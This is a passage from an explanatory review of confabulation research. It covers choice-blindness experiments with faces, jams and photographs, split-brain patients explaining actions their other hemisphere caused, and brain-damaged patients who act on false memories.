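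The researchers also raise the more radical possibility that, if people explain choices they didn't make as easily as choices they did, their ordinary explanations may be confabulations too. The ratings can't establish this, because similar answers can have different sources. Vogel (2024) points out in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis from the Lund group, that switched trials also differ from ordinary life. People in these experiments confabulate after someone has given them false information about what they chose, rather than spontaneously.

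### Jam, moral questions and an election

Faces are hard to describe, and few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) therefore tried the method in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared a pair of jams and a pair of teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so the experimenters could switch the contents by turning a jar upside down. For each shopper, they switched either the jams or the teas. After choosing, the shopper tasted or smelled the supposed favourite again and explained what was good about it.

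Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the switches and claimed after the test to have noticed another 6% or 7%. In about 12% of cases, they said the sample now seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter, but did not realise it was a different product. Together, these cases make up about a third of the switches. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or mango and aniseed tea, shoppers detected fewer than half of the switches by any measure. They also rated the two samples as easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea.

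Half of the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose. This made no difference to how often they detected the switch for jam, and for tea it lowered detection from 46% to 20%, although Hall and colleagues had expected it to make shoppers more careful. They suggest that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, or that some people without a gift claimed to have noticed the switch when they hadn't, which is the explanation they favour. Under either explanation, what people say about a switch can differ from what they noticed.

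*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) mentions two studies that extended the method to weightier subjects. In a 2012 survey on moral issues that Swedes were debating, participants failed to notice half of the answers that had been switched to the opposite of the view they had just given. In a study published in 2013, the Lund group used the same method a week before a national election and strongly influenced people's voting intentions. Vogel counts at least 60 studies that have found choice blindness, on subjects including financial decisions, religious attitudes and eyewitness identification.

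People notice switches much more often in some other settings. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the switches. Adults who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost every altered answer. Choice blindness is common across many topics, but the rate for unfamiliar faces is a poor guide to how often people would accept a false version of something they know well.

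### Effects on later preferences

Johansson and colleagues also tested whether people go on to prefer the face they were told they had chosen. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs, explained six of their choices and rated both faces in those six pairs. In three of the six, the experimenter had switched the chosen face for the other one. Everyone then chose from all the pairs again, without switches, and rated the faces one at a time.

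| | Ordinary trials | Switched trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Rated the original choice above the rejected face, at first | by 1.49 points | by −0.35 points |
| Rated the original choice above the rejected face, at the end | by 1.2 points | by 0.2 points |

The ratings used a ten-point scale, and the figures for switched trials include the switches that people detected. People returned to their original choice only 43.8% of the time after undetected switches, compared with 82.5% after detected ones. This difference is hard to interpret because someone with only a slight preference is probably both less likely to notice a switch and more likely to choose differently next time, even without a switch. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because the experimenters decided at random which choices to switch.

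People had also spent longer looking at the rejected face on switched trials, and people often come to like what they have seen more of. To test whether this explained their later choices, Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 more people. Half had ordinary switched trials. The other half sometimes held the photo of the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. The second group repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time after holding the rejected photo, compared with 61.6% for the first group after a switch. This suggests that believing you chose a face matters more than looking at it. However, the difference only just reached statistical significance, and the test treated several choices by the same person as independent, which makes a result look stronger than it is.

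Vogel describes a related study in which pairs of people jointly chose a flatmate from two photographs. After accepting a switch, the pairs tended to favour the person they had originally rejected when they chose together again. But when they chose separately, their preferences hadn't changed. At least in this setting, people seem to have kept to what they thought they had agreed, without coming to like the other candidate more.

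### Noticing without saying so

In everyday life, people usually notice when they get something they didn't choose, such as the wrong dish in a restaurant. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people in choice-blindness experiments also notice the switch but don't say so. They ran two experiments at the University of Tübingen designed to reveal this covert detection.

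In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On eight trials the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected. The photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, and then they explained their choice aloud. At the end the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special, told them about the switches, and gave them a sheet of all 30 pairs on which to mark the switched ones.

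Participants reported 56.4% of the switches at the time. They later identified 83.3% of the switches they had not reported (115 of 138), and they rarely marked unswitched pairs as switched. The gap was clearest for the first switch, which only 10 of the 41 participants mentioned when it happened but 31 later identified.

When the experimenter asked participants if they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 mentioned the switches before hearing about them. Ten participants had never reported a switch during the task. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. One participant reacted to the first two switches with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then calmly explained the choice anyway. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a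 mistake.

The second experiment had 23 participants and used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like those in the Lund studies. Participants reported 59.8% of the switches at the time, about the same as before, but later identified only 29.4% of the unreported ones (20 of 68).

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Reported switches identified later | 86.5% | 52.7% |
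| Unreported switches identified later | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Unswitched pairs marked by mistake | 3.3% | 8.7% |

The low figure for faces does not mean that only 29.4% of the silent participants had noticed. People later failed to pick out almost half of the face switches that they had reported aloud, so the memory test clearly misses many switches that people noticed. The table allows a rough correction:

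share noticed = (unreported switches identified − pairs marked by mistake) ÷ (reported switches identified − pairs marked by mistake)

This gives (83.3 − 3.3) ÷ (86.5 − 3.3), or about 96%, for the colour photographs, and (29.4 − 8.7) ÷ (52.7 − 8.7), or about 47%, for the faces. The calculation assumes that people who noticed the switch but didn't say so remembered it as well as people who reported it, and that people who missed it could only guess. Because there were only 68 unreported face switches, the true share for faces could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

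Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that 65.5% of all unreported switches were covert detections. But this average depends on how many people took part in each experiment, and it doesn't describe the results for either the photographs or the faces very well.

### What the pupils add

Pupils widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, pupils widened more on switched trials than on ordinary ones, even when people did not report the switch. Pupil size could not predict better than chance whether someone would report a switch. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people were surprised whether or not they reported it.

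The pupil evidence is weakest for the switches that people neither reported nor identified later. In the colour experiment, the researchers had only 16 usable recordings of these trials, from 11 people, and could not distinguish the pupil responses from those on ordinary trials. In the face experiment, the pupils did widen on such trials. People may have noticed the switch and then forgotten it, or their bodies may have responded to a mismatch they were never aware of. Some of the widening could also be a response to a less appealing picture, since switched trials always showed a picture the person had rejected, while ordinary trials showed the one they had chosen. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to show people rejected pictures openly, as Johansson and colleagues did in their test of mere exposure.

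The Lund group published its own pupil study in 2023, and accounts of it conflict. According to Vogel, pupil size differed very little between unreported switches and ordinary trials, which counts against covert detection. Grassi and colleagues say the study found wider pupils on all switched trials, and still wider ones when people reported the switch.

The two groups also draw different conclusions from brain scans. Vogel scanned 57 people during a choice-blindness task and found that regions involved in monitoring rewards and errors were more active when people reported a switch. No region became more active when they failed to report one. Grassi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that switched trials trigger error signals, but Vogel describes those signals only for reported switches. Vogel did find extra activity in areas linked to memory and mental effort while people explained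 a choice after an unreported switch, and suggests that a true memory of the choice was conflicting with a false belief about it. The activity would also fit someone who knew that the picture was wrong and was working out what to say.

### Whether the objection applies to the card trick

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. Someone at a computer can easily blame a faulty program or a slip of the finger. Someone who has pointed at a card and then received what looks like the same card would have a harder time finding an innocent explanation. The Tübingen participants also went through eight switches instead of three, so they had more chances to become suspicious. In both experiments, participants reported later switches more often than earlier ones.

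Participants marked the switched pairs only after learning about the switches, and Grassi and colleagues accept that hindsight may have affected the answers. A person who missed a switch could look at the sheet, remember praising the picture of a lake, see that she much prefers the mountain next to it, and work out that the computer must have switched them. Hindsight can't explain why some people brought up the switches before the experimenter did, but most of them had already reported at least one switch during the task. Of the ten who had reported none, the researchers quote three who described the switches before learning about them. For the rest, the evidence of covert detection comes mainly from what they said and marked afterwards.

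The two laboratories' results differ most in what participants said once they knew about the trick. All 41 participants in the first Tübingen experiment, and all 22 who answered the question in the second, said they had noticed switches. The researchers in the original card experiment asked much the same question, but the total reported was still no more than 26% of switches. Participants who had kept quiet out of politeness could have spoken up at that point, since the experimenter had just admitted to tricking them. Hall and colleagues make a similar argument about the jam and tea. They told shoppers about the switch before asking for the last time whether they had noticed it, so anyone eager to please should have said yes. They add that many people were visibly astonished. This makes it unlikely that most of the silent participants in the card and jam experiments knew what had happened,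 although some may have been embarrassed to admit that they had made up their reasons.

Grassi and colleagues suggest another explanation for the card experiments: a good trick persuades people that they misremember. A woman who recalls choosing the blonde but is holding a picture of a brunette may sensibly trust the picture over her memory. This may well be right, but it explains how she came to confabulate, since she sincerely believes that she chose the brunette and gives false reasons for doing so.

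In another of Vogel's experiments, people relied on outside evidence so heavily that they rejected choices they had made. Eighty people selected a face by dragging a cursor to it. On some trials the computer forced the cursor towards the wrong face but showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected it on 59% of these trials, with great confidence, and were much less likely to choose it the second time. They seem to have reasoned that because the cursor went to the wrong face, the face they were shown couldn't be their choice.

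### Suspicion and instructions

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether people accept switches partly because they trust the experimenter. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and then clicked a button to give a reason, such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". One button was labelled "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, some students saw a fake error message and went for help. An actor playing a researcher fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how. The other students saw no error message.

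Before the interruption, the three groups had reported between 11% and 15% of switches. The next switch came two trials after the interruption, and 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had met neither. By the last switch, the groups no longer differed significantly. In a second experiment, an actor in the waiting room praised or criticised the laboratory. Five of the 20 students who heard the criticism reported the first switch, and none of the 21 who heard the praise did. In an online experiment with 442 people, a welcome message that made the experimenters sound experienced or inexperienced had a similar but smaller effect. The effect faded over later switches in both of these experiments too.

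Marchant and colleagues suggest that a switch produces a vague sense that something is wrong, which people report only if it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how likely they think a mistake is and how awkward it would be to mention one. The first of these can be written as a rule about odds:

odds of a switch = odds expected beforehand × (how often a picture feels wrong after a switch ÷ how often it feels wrong otherwise)

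Suppose a picture feels wrong 20 times as often after a switch as otherwise. A student who trusts the laboratory and puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against a switch should still put them at 50 to 1 against when the picture feels wrong. She will probably blame her memory. A student who has just watched the experimenter struggle with the computer might start at 20 to 1 against, and the same feeling would bring her to even odds. Both students had the same experience, so it would be misleading to call only one of them blind to her choice.

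The experiments don't show whether the incompetent researcher made people more likely to believe that a switch had happened or just more willing to say so. In the waiting-room and online experiments, people who had a low opinion of the experimenters also claimed slightly more often that ordinary trials had been switched, which suggests that they had become more willing to complain in general.

Vogel tried to remove the reluctance altogether. Two hundred people chose between faces online, selected the facial feature that had mattered most to them, and could press a button to say they preferred the other face. On eight trials the computer showed them the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Half of the participants didn't know about the switches and missed 58% of them. The other half were warned about the switches and told to catch them, but still missed 24%. When participants in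 both groups chose again later, they tended to favour the faces that the computer had wrongly presented as theirs.

These participants had no obvious reason to keep quiet, so the 24% are the best evidence that people can fail to notice a switch, although some may have been inattentive, which is hard to check online. The two figures also set a rough limit on covert detection. If the instructions only led people who would have noticed anyway to speak up, then 34 of every 58 unreported switches in the uninformed group, or 59%, were covert detections. If the instructions only made people look more carefully, none were. The true share in this experiment probably lies between these extremes, which is compatible with the 47% estimate for faces in the Tübingen data.

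Vogel's result also partly contradicts Johansson and colleagues, who had "no doubt" in 2005 that most people would spot the switches immediately if their task was to look for them. Most people who were looking for the switches did spot most of them, but a substantial number still went unnoticed.

### If many people notice and stay silent

Someone who knows that the picture is wrong but still gives reasons for choosing it is not confabulating, because she knows what she chose. She resembles Swati, the imagined shopper who takes "why?" as a request for a good reason to buy the stockings. If about half of the people who accept a switched face on a computer know that it is wrong, healthy people confabulate much less often than such experiments have suggested. Perhaps hardly any of the apparent confabulation is real when the photographs are distinctive and in colour.

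Covert detection could also explain the changes in preference. Grassi and colleagues think that many people who were nearly indifferent between two pictures noticed that they had been given the wrong one, decided it was acceptable, and changed their minds. Someone who knowingly did this might well choose that picture next time. Her later choice would then show that her original preference was weak, but not that she was mistaken about it.

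Even so, people clearly do confabulate in some of these experiments. Vogel's participants missed switches they were trying to catch, then named the feature that had supposedly decided their choice. Whether the speaker was mistaken or playing along also makes little difference to a listener. In the 2005 experiment, raters could not tell reasons for a rejected face from reasons for a chosen one by their confidence, detail or emotion. A fluent and confident explanation is therefore weak evidence that the speaker is reporting the real reason for her choice.

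Catching a switch also requires less self-knowledge than the debate about choice blindness sometimes implies. Vogel points out that people could in principle detect a switch without any introspective access to their preferences, just by noticing that the picture has changed. A woman who remembers pointing at the blonde will object when she gets the brunette, and if the experimenter then hands her the right picture, she may say that she liked the smile. The Tübingen experiments don't test whether that is true. They show that people often know what they chose even when they seem not to, but not how well they know their reasons.

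## Split-brain patients who explain what the other hemisphere did

Someone who explains why she chose a switched photograph has seen both pictures and pointed at one of them, so she may know more than she says. In a small number of epilepsy patients, the hemisphere that controls speech can apparently lack the information entirely. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres, to keep seizures from spreading. The operation, called a callosotomy, is a last resort for severe epilepsy and is now rare.

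The operation has surprisingly little effect on everyday life. Patients generally behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged, according to *Split-Brain* (2020), a review by de Haan, Corballis and other researchers who disagree about what the operation does to consciousness. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* reports that patients also keep their verbal IQ and problem-solving ability. The strange results appear when an experimenter gives information to only one hemisphere.

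### Reaching one hemisphere at a time

Each hemisphere first receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. Each also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, although both can move both upper arms. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Most people don't notice this arrangement because the corpus callosum quickly passes information between the hemispheres.

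In a typical experiment, the patient stares at a dot on a screen while a picture appears to one side of it for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move. If the picture is on the right, the patient can name it. If it is on the left, the patient often claims to have seen nothing, but can use the left hand to pick out a matching object. Touch gives similar results. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes an example from the neuroscientist Michael Miller. A patient whose eyes are closed can't say that the object in their left hand is a comb. But if Miller tells the patient to use it, they run it through their hair.

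### The chicken and the shovel

The most famous explanation in this research came from a boy known as P.S., whose history LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) describe in *A Divided Mind*. He had severe convulsions at about age two, with a focus in the left side of his brain. Seizures returned when he was ten and became untreatable, and surgeons cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. His right hemisphere could not speak, but it understood language unusually well. When the experimenters flashed the key words of a question to it, P.S. could spell an answer in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When they asked this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but he said aloud that he would be a draftsman. He could not name the flashed words, so his left hemisphere had apparently not received them.

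Joseph LeDoux and Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken's claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, and both choices were correct. When they asked him about the choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga describes the test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) and says the explanation came "quick as a flash".

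P.S.'s left hemisphere had seen the claw and could see his left hand pointing to the shovel, but it had not seen the snow. Chicken sheds do need cleaning, so his answer was a plausible guess from that information. The first half of the answer was true and the second half false, and he seems to have been equally sure of both. As with a switched photograph, the experimenters could tell that this explanation was wrong because they had supplied the real cause. Gazzaniga reports that both hemispheres did this task easily, so the left hand's correct choice was probably not luck, although a random choice among four pictures would be right a quarter of the time.

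Patients have also given mistaken explanations for obeying commands that only the right hemisphere saw. In an example that Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain* takes from Gazzaniga, the command was "Walk". The patient got up and began to walk, and when asked why, said something about going to get a Coke. On another occasion, P.S. saw the command "laugh", laughed, and told the experimenters that they had a funny way of making a living. Explanations like these are often true. The first patient may well have wanted a Coke, but began walking because of the command.

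Another example, one of Gazzaniga's favourites, is less convincing. According to Discover Magazine's *the last of the split brain patients*, he flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient replied that nobody wants a sad face around. But many people asked to draw a face draw a smiling one anyway. The word "smile" may have had no effect on the drawing, in which case the patient's explanation could be true.

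Patients do not always have an explanation. Another patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" was shown to his right hemisphere. According to de Haan and colleagues, his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

### The interpreter

Gazzaniga attributes these explanations to the interpreter, a process in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for the causes of events. It also explains the patient's own behaviour, including behaviour it did not cause. Gazzaniga thinks everyone has an interpreter, and that it may be why people feel like a single self even though many specialised systems produce their behaviour. He also sees an obvious advantage in having one, since a person who knows why something happened can cope better if it happens again.

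If the left hemisphere is always filling gaps with likely stories, it should make similar mistakes in other tasks, and in memory tests it does. According to Gazzaniga, the left hemispheres of split-brain patients report many things that were not part of the original experience, while their right hemispheres give a much more accurate account.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe what may be a new case of the interpreter at work. TJ, a right-handed woman who had the operation at 49, tried to copy patterns with coloured cubes. Using her right hand, she couldn't arrange four cubes in a square, and after some effort she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly copied five of six patterns correctly, which would have been difficult if she couldn't see properly. The researchers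 call this an anecdotal observation, and TJ attempted only two patterns with her right hand. Her explanation was also reasonable at the time, because her better hand had failed at a simple visual task and she hadn't yet tried her left.

### Guessing where a light will appear

In 2000, George Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga tested the interpreter hypothesis with a guessing game. The player predicts which of two events will happen next, such as a light appearing at the top or bottom of a screen. The order is random, but one event is more common. People usually match the frequencies, so if the light appears at the top 75% of the time, they guess "top" about 75% of the time. In split-brain patients, the left hemisphere roughly did the same, while the right hemisphere came closer to always choosing the more common event, which is the better strategy.

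The cost of matching is easy to calculate. If the commoner event has probability *p*, and the guesses follow the same frequencies but are otherwise unrelated to the events, then:

share of correct guesses = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With a 75/25 split, a person who guesses "top" on 75% of trials and "bottom" on the rest is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone who always guesses "top" is right 75% of the time. With the 80/20 split that Gazzaniga uses as an example in Scientific American, the figures are 68% and 80%.

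Matching looks foolish only because the order is random. If the light followed a pattern, such as three times at the top and then once at the bottom, someone who worked it out would be right every time, compared with 75% of the time for someone who always guessed "top". Gazzaniga thinks the left hemisphere matches because it is looking for such a pattern. He says that when experimenters ask it to explain its behavior, it always has a theory, "no matter how outlandish". The right hemisphere tends to settle on the more common event, as rats do.

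This is better evidence than a memorable remark, because the researchers could count the guesses over many trials. It also shows that the hemisphere that can explain its choices does not always choose better. But matching is only an indirect sign of theorising, since a person could match frequencies out of habit. Miller and a colleague later found that the right hemisphere also matched frequencies when the task involved faces, which it is good at processing. Which hemisphere searches for patterns may therefore depend partly on which is better suited to the material.

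### How divided a split brain is

People usually interpret the shovel test by assuming that whatever produced P.S.'s spoken answer had no access to the snow scene. Results published in 2017 by the psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues complicate that interpretation. In *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, Neuroskeptic summarises their tests of two patients, DDC and DDV. Both could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side of the screen. They also said that they saw the whole visual field and felt in control of their whole body. But DDC could not tell whether two things on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves consciousness and the control of action largely undivided.

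de Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto and several of his critics, agree that split-brain patients can detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field. They suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify it or find its name. They disagree about how the patients do this, and consider three possible explanations:

- Information may cross through connections deeper in the brain, which the surgeons leave intact.
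- Each hemisphere may have enough control over the arm on its own side to make simple responses.
- The hemispheres may pass each other cues through the body, for example by a slight movement of the eyes or face that an observer might not see.

Joe once used cues of the third sort openly. Experimenters flashed a digit to his right hemisphere and trained him to guess it aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number, until he said the right one. Some researchers see two minds here. De Haan and colleagues point out that it could also be one person who knows the number and needs help to say it.

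A split-brain patient's two hemispheres can appear to share information when each has only added its own picture to the same drawing. Gazzaniga and a colleague flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. The researchers thought the hemispheres had communicated until they tried "sky" and "scraper", and the patient drew a sky above a scraping tool instead of a tall building.

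Larger samples also provide evidence that simple responses survive the operation but take longer. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* pools 50 years of data from a test in which people press a button when they see a flash. Patients with a completely cut corpus callosum responded an estimated 36 to 61 milliseconds more slowly when the flash was on the opposite side from the hand they were using, a longer delay than in healthy people.

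Information passing between the hemispheres does not explain P.S.'s mistake. If the snow scene had reached the system that produced his answer, he could have given the right reason for choosing the shovel. Extra communication should make patients' explanations more accurate, so it is more likely to have hidden some confabulations than to have created them. If P.S. had a single consciousness, as Pinto proposes, he may have seen the snow but been unable to put it into words. His explanation of the shovel would still have been false. De Haan and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to say whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two.

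### A centimetre of remaining fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients who had their operations as adults and whose speech depended on the left hemisphere. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in a part called the splenium.

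In one test, an experimenter touched the blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another, the patient had to feel an object with one hand and name it.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch located on the same hand | Touch located on the other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
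| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TJ did only one naming trial with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing in it. Yet she had no trouble locating touches on that hand when she could respond with it.

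BT showed no sign of disconnection in any test. This surprised the researchers, who had expected him to fail the tests of touch because the splenium mainly carries visual information. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found a matching result in brain scans. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, and this coordination was severely disrupted only in those with none. Even after a complete cut, some networks for sensation and movement still appeared coordinated, according to a later abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, although the patients' behaviour showed disconnection.

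BT's brain may have adapted by the time researchers first tested him, almost six years after his operation. Some earlier patients with only the splenium left had shown partial disconnection within the first six months. Nobody tested BT in those months, so it is also possible that he never had any symptoms.

Bekir and colleagues found no sign of unified control of action in the other three patients, which they see as evidence against Pinto's claim that such control remains unified. They think hidden cues may explain Pinto's results. But the two sets of patients are hard to compare. These three had their operations between 6 and 34 months before the tests, while Pinto's patients had theirs decades before and had much longer to adapt. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since it is easier to report that something appeared on the left than to say how many fingers someone is holding up there.

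NR also had only five trials with his left hand. He named three of the five objects, when guessing would have given him about one. Bekir and colleagues count this as chance-level performance because it just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), but with so few trials, that is weak evidence that he couldn't name objects held in that hand.

### How far to trust the famous cases

About a dozen patients account for most of the research, according to Discover Magazine, and almost all of them had lived with epilepsy for years. Myers (1984) acknowledges the usual worries that the sample is small, that patients differ from one another, and that either the epilepsy or the missing connections may have changed how their brains work. But Myers thinks the patients are probably representative, because they had no significant damage elsewhere and their hemispheres had specialised normally before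 surgery. This is harder to believe of P.S., whose seizures began in the left hemisphere at the age of two. They could well have affected how his language developed, which might be why his right hemisphere had so much of it. LeDoux and colleagues warn that his case shows what is possible rather than what is normal.

The command cases depend on exceptional patients whose right hemispheres can read a command such as "Walk." In his 1998 article, Gazzaniga wrote that the first three patients had been unusual and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. Patients may also change over time. One patient, J.W., became able to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after surgery.

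Another weakness is that the best-known explanations are retold as single episodes. The retellings omit how many times an experimenter asked a patient to explain something the left hand had done, and how often the patient answered "I don't know." Without those counts, nobody can work out how often even split-brain patients confabulate about their actions. A funny explanation is also much more likely to be retold than an admission of ignorance.

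### What carries over to intact brains

One case is enough to prove that a person can act competently and still fluently give a wrong explanation for the action. The split-brain patient P.S. chose the right picture with his left hand, then confidently gave a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

P.S.'s case is an uncertain guide to how often healthy people make the same mistake, because surgeons had cut the fibres that would have carried the information he lacked. A healthy person has all of those fibres, and BT managed with about a centimetre of them. If healthy people also explain their behaviour without access to its causes, the reason must be something other than a missing connection between the hemispheres. Gazzaniga proposes that many specialised systems in an intact brain work separately, and that the interpreter receives information about only some of what they do. The split-brain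 cases make this easier to imagine, but the evidence that it happens in healthy people has to come from experiments on them.

Healthy people may also be better at catching their own mistakes. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, a review of research on split-brain, brain-damaged, delusional and healthy people, proposes that the left hemisphere forms hypotheses while the right tests them and rejects those that conflict with reality. On this account, a callosotomy hides the cause of some actions from the speaking hemisphere and also cuts it off from the process most likely to reject a bad guess. P.S.'s right hemisphere had seen the snow and could presumably have rejected the chicken shed explanation, but it had no way to correct what he said.

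## Confabulation after brain damage and its effect on action

P.S. pointed to the right picture, so his mistaken remark about the chicken shed did him no harm. Other patients confabulate about where they are or what their bodies can do, and they often get into trouble. *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality* (Schnider, 2003) describes a dentist recovering in hospital after an artery burst in his brain. He repeatedly walked out because he believed patients were waiting at his clinic. A tax accountant with a head injury left because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director.

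In the late nineteenth century, the psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff noticed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. Other clinicians soon called these accounts confabulations. The condition, now called Korsakoff's syndrome, results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually in heavy drinkers. It destroys memory for personal events but largely spares general knowledge. Hirstein (2000) writes in *Self-Deception and Confabulation* that a patient who remembers nothing of yesterday may still describe it in detail, either by inventing events or by recounting a much older memory.

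Similar false memories follow damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets. Schnider's patients nearly always built their stories out of real events. A 58-year-old woman insisted that she had to feed her baby, though her child was over 30. Patients seldom give up these beliefs when faced with contrary evidence. One patient in Berne admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

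### Patients who act on false memories

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, studied 29 patients with severe amnesia, three of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome. Ten of the 29 acted on their confabulations. Five of those ten repeatedly tried to leave the ward to go to work. One man thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, although both visited him regularly. One woman kept preparing for dinner guests.

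Patients who confabulate more are not always more likely to act on their false beliefs. In one study, patients answered a questionnaire about their lives, general knowledge and present circumstances, on which healthy people normally don't confabulate. One man with Korsakoff's syndrome confabulated only once but acted on his false beliefs, while another confabulated seven times and did not. The patient who confabulated most, with 21 false answers, said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy, and he mostly stayed in his bedroom.

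Schnider attributes the confabulations that patients act on to the failure of a filter. Anything a person sees or thinks about can call up memories, many of them irrelevant to the present. Normally the rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex suppresses the irrelevant ones. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, places this suppression 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, based on electrical recordings from healthy people, who recognise what the memory is about only at 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the filter fails, the dentist experiences his old habit of going to his clinic as something he has to do today. He doesn't doubt this, because the filtering should have happened before he was aware of the memory.

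To test this, Nahum and colleagues showed patients a long series of pictures and asked them to point out any that appeared twice. About an hour later they showed the same pictures in a different order and asked for repeats within the new series only. Every picture now looked familiar, so the patients had to tell whether they had seen it in this series or just in the earlier one. The researchers scored their confusion as follows:

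confusion = (false alarms ÷ correct detections in the second series) − (false alarms ÷ correct detections in the first)

A patient who detects 30 repeats each time, but whose false alarms rise from 3 to 18, scores 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5.

Another experiment tested whether patients learn when an expected event stops happening. They saw two faces and predicted which would get a black disk on its nose. The disk kept appearing on the same face until one trial when it didn't appear. This meant it had moved to the other face, so patients should then have switched their prediction. Schnider thinks the filter relies on this kind of learning, which would explain why the dentist never stopped expecting dental patients who were never there.

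| Average result | Patients who acted on confabulations | Other amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations on the questionnaire | 10 | 5 |
| Correct answers about self, place, situation and time (out of 20) | 9.3 | 16.6 |
| Confusion between the picture series | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Failures to switch faces | 74% | 24% |
| Answers about things that don't exist (out of 15) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The groups differ in orientation partly by definition, because Nahum and colleagues counted disorientation among the signs of this kind of confabulation. Together, the face test and a delayed recall test correctly classified 93% of patients. But the researchers derived the classification rule from the same patients, so it would probably be less accurate with new ones.

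Schnider's follow-up of eight patients is more persuasive. Seven eventually stopped confabulating, and performance on the picture test returned to normal only in those who stopped. Their other memory and reasoning scores followed their recovery much less closely. An earlier experiment with four rounds of pictures also counts against the idea that these patients simply store new events too weakly. Amnesic patients who confabulated and those who didn't were equally poor at spotting repeats, but only the confabulators made more and more false alarms over the rounds.

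An older theory is that patients make things up to hide embarrassing gaps in their memory. The last row of the table comes from a test of this theory, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", which nobody can answer from memory because she doesn't exist. Twenty of the 25 patients tested never offered an answer, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *A neurophenomenological model*, a 2015 article that traces confabulation to a disturbed awareness of time, similarly notes in its review of the evidence that patients asked what they did on 13 March 1985 don't usually invent something. However, the patients in the test who did explain the non-existent items also tended to confabulate more on the questionnaire. Gap-filling may therefore account for some of what patients say, but it poorly explains why the dentist left the hospital.

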